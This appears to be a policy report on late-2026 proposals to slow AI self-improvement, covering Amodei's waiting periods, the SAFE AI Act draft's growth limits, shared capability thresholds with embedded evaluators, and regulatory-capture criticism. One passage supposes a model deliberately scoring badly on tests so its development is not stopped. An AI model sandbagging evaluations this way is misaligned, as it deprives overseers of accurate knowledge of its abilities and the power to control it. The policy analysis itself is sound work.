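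The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) objected in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait was hopelessly inadequate. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations would separate the start of self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. The Straits Times saw the gap between Amodei's recommendation and his company's practice as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei said that the waiting period might grow, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting on its successor at once.

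### A legal limit on growth

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would restrict the results of research instead of the tools. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to block dangerous models. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline before the draft, on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

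An inspector could check a growth limit by giving successive models the same tests and measuring how quickly the scores rise over time. A growth limit has the advantage that it would apply regardless of the cause, whereas Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration requires someone to judge whether AI plausibly caused the speed-up.

The measurements would still be open to manipulation. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, and a company that the government had ordered to slow down would choose a method that gave a low figure. It could also withhold its best model from the tests or make little effort to bring out the model's abilities, although evaluators inside the company would have a good chance of noticing.

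It also matters whose growth the government limits. Under a cap of ten points a year on some capability index, a company 20 points behind the leader would need at least two years to reach the leader's present level, even if it only copied well-known methods and created no new danger. Limiting only companies at the frontier would solve this, but a company just behind the leader could then advance freely until it caught up.

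A growth limit would also not apply to a company that relied heavily on AI to do its research but progressed at the usual pace. And the limit would only delay a dangerous capability, so the law would need other rules for the capability itself.

The draft's timing is another weakness. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after the year in which Lifland's group expects AI systems to become more useful to a company than human researchers.

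### One threshold for every company

Anthropic's condition in June, that others stop on the same terms, requires a way to verify that they have. Amodei's proposed law would therefore include common capability thresholds. According to Parekh, a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. Government or licensed third parties would have to test models, and embedded evaluators would have access similar to employees', much as bank supervisors do. The institution the leaders called for could in principle extend these checks to other countries.

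An inspector would run the same tests on public and unreleased models at every company and report which models exceeded the limit. This would remove much of the uncertainty that caused cooperation to fail in the climate games, since each company would know the limit and which of its rivals' models exceeded it. But nobody has agreed on what to measure or where to set the limit.

One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Parekh reports that Amodei credited OpenAI with proposing it as a measure of capability. It takes little compute to calculate and leaves little to a grader's judgement. But later training can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its research accelerated.

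A model might also do badly on a test on purpose if it could tell that a good score would stop its development, and a government could hide an entire laboratory. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware verification, technology that would let outsiders check how AI chips are being used. He hopes it could support an agreement that includes both China and the United States. The most immediate obstacle is Trump's rejection of international schemes. Aguirre, by contrast, wants to halt self-improvement now, so that no one would need to decide how much of it to allow.

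### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the technology investor whom Trump made his AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by burdening smaller competitors. In August 2026 Sacks argued that Amodei's approach to regulation would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits. He also argued that AI was too powerful to centralise, as quoted in Fortune (2026). He made these objections before Amodei proposed the waiting period and before the SAFE AI Act draft came out, but they apply to both.

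There is some evidence for the charge. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act, served the company's business interests and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. That would be a different kind of capture from the one Sacks described, because the rules would be too soft on everyone rather than too hard on newcomers.

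The charge applies less well to the November proposals, which cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up would not face a 60-day wait. Amodei also opposed using a federal law to override stronger state laws or to weaken companies' liability. Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) agreed with him on both, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

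O'Callahan (2026), who signed the employees' letter, answered the suspicion in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* by saying that everyone he knew who had signed it was sincere. That is probably true, but a company can still benefit from rules that its employees sincerely want. Lawmakers can address the problem more directly by having someone other than the companies write the thresholds and choose the evaluators. Sacks's point about China is harder to answer. Lifland and colleagues may be right that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy, but it would not stop them from making their own advances.

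### The Global Call's deadline

As of 5 December, governments had not reached the enforceable agreement that the Global Call for AI Red Lines called for by the end of 2026, and nothing suggests they will in the remaining weeks. The closest they have come is the leaders' call of 21 September, which is not binding, names no red line and lacks the signatures of the two countries with the strongest AI industries.

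Governments have taken smaller steps. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, which is also the Global Call's deadline. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.
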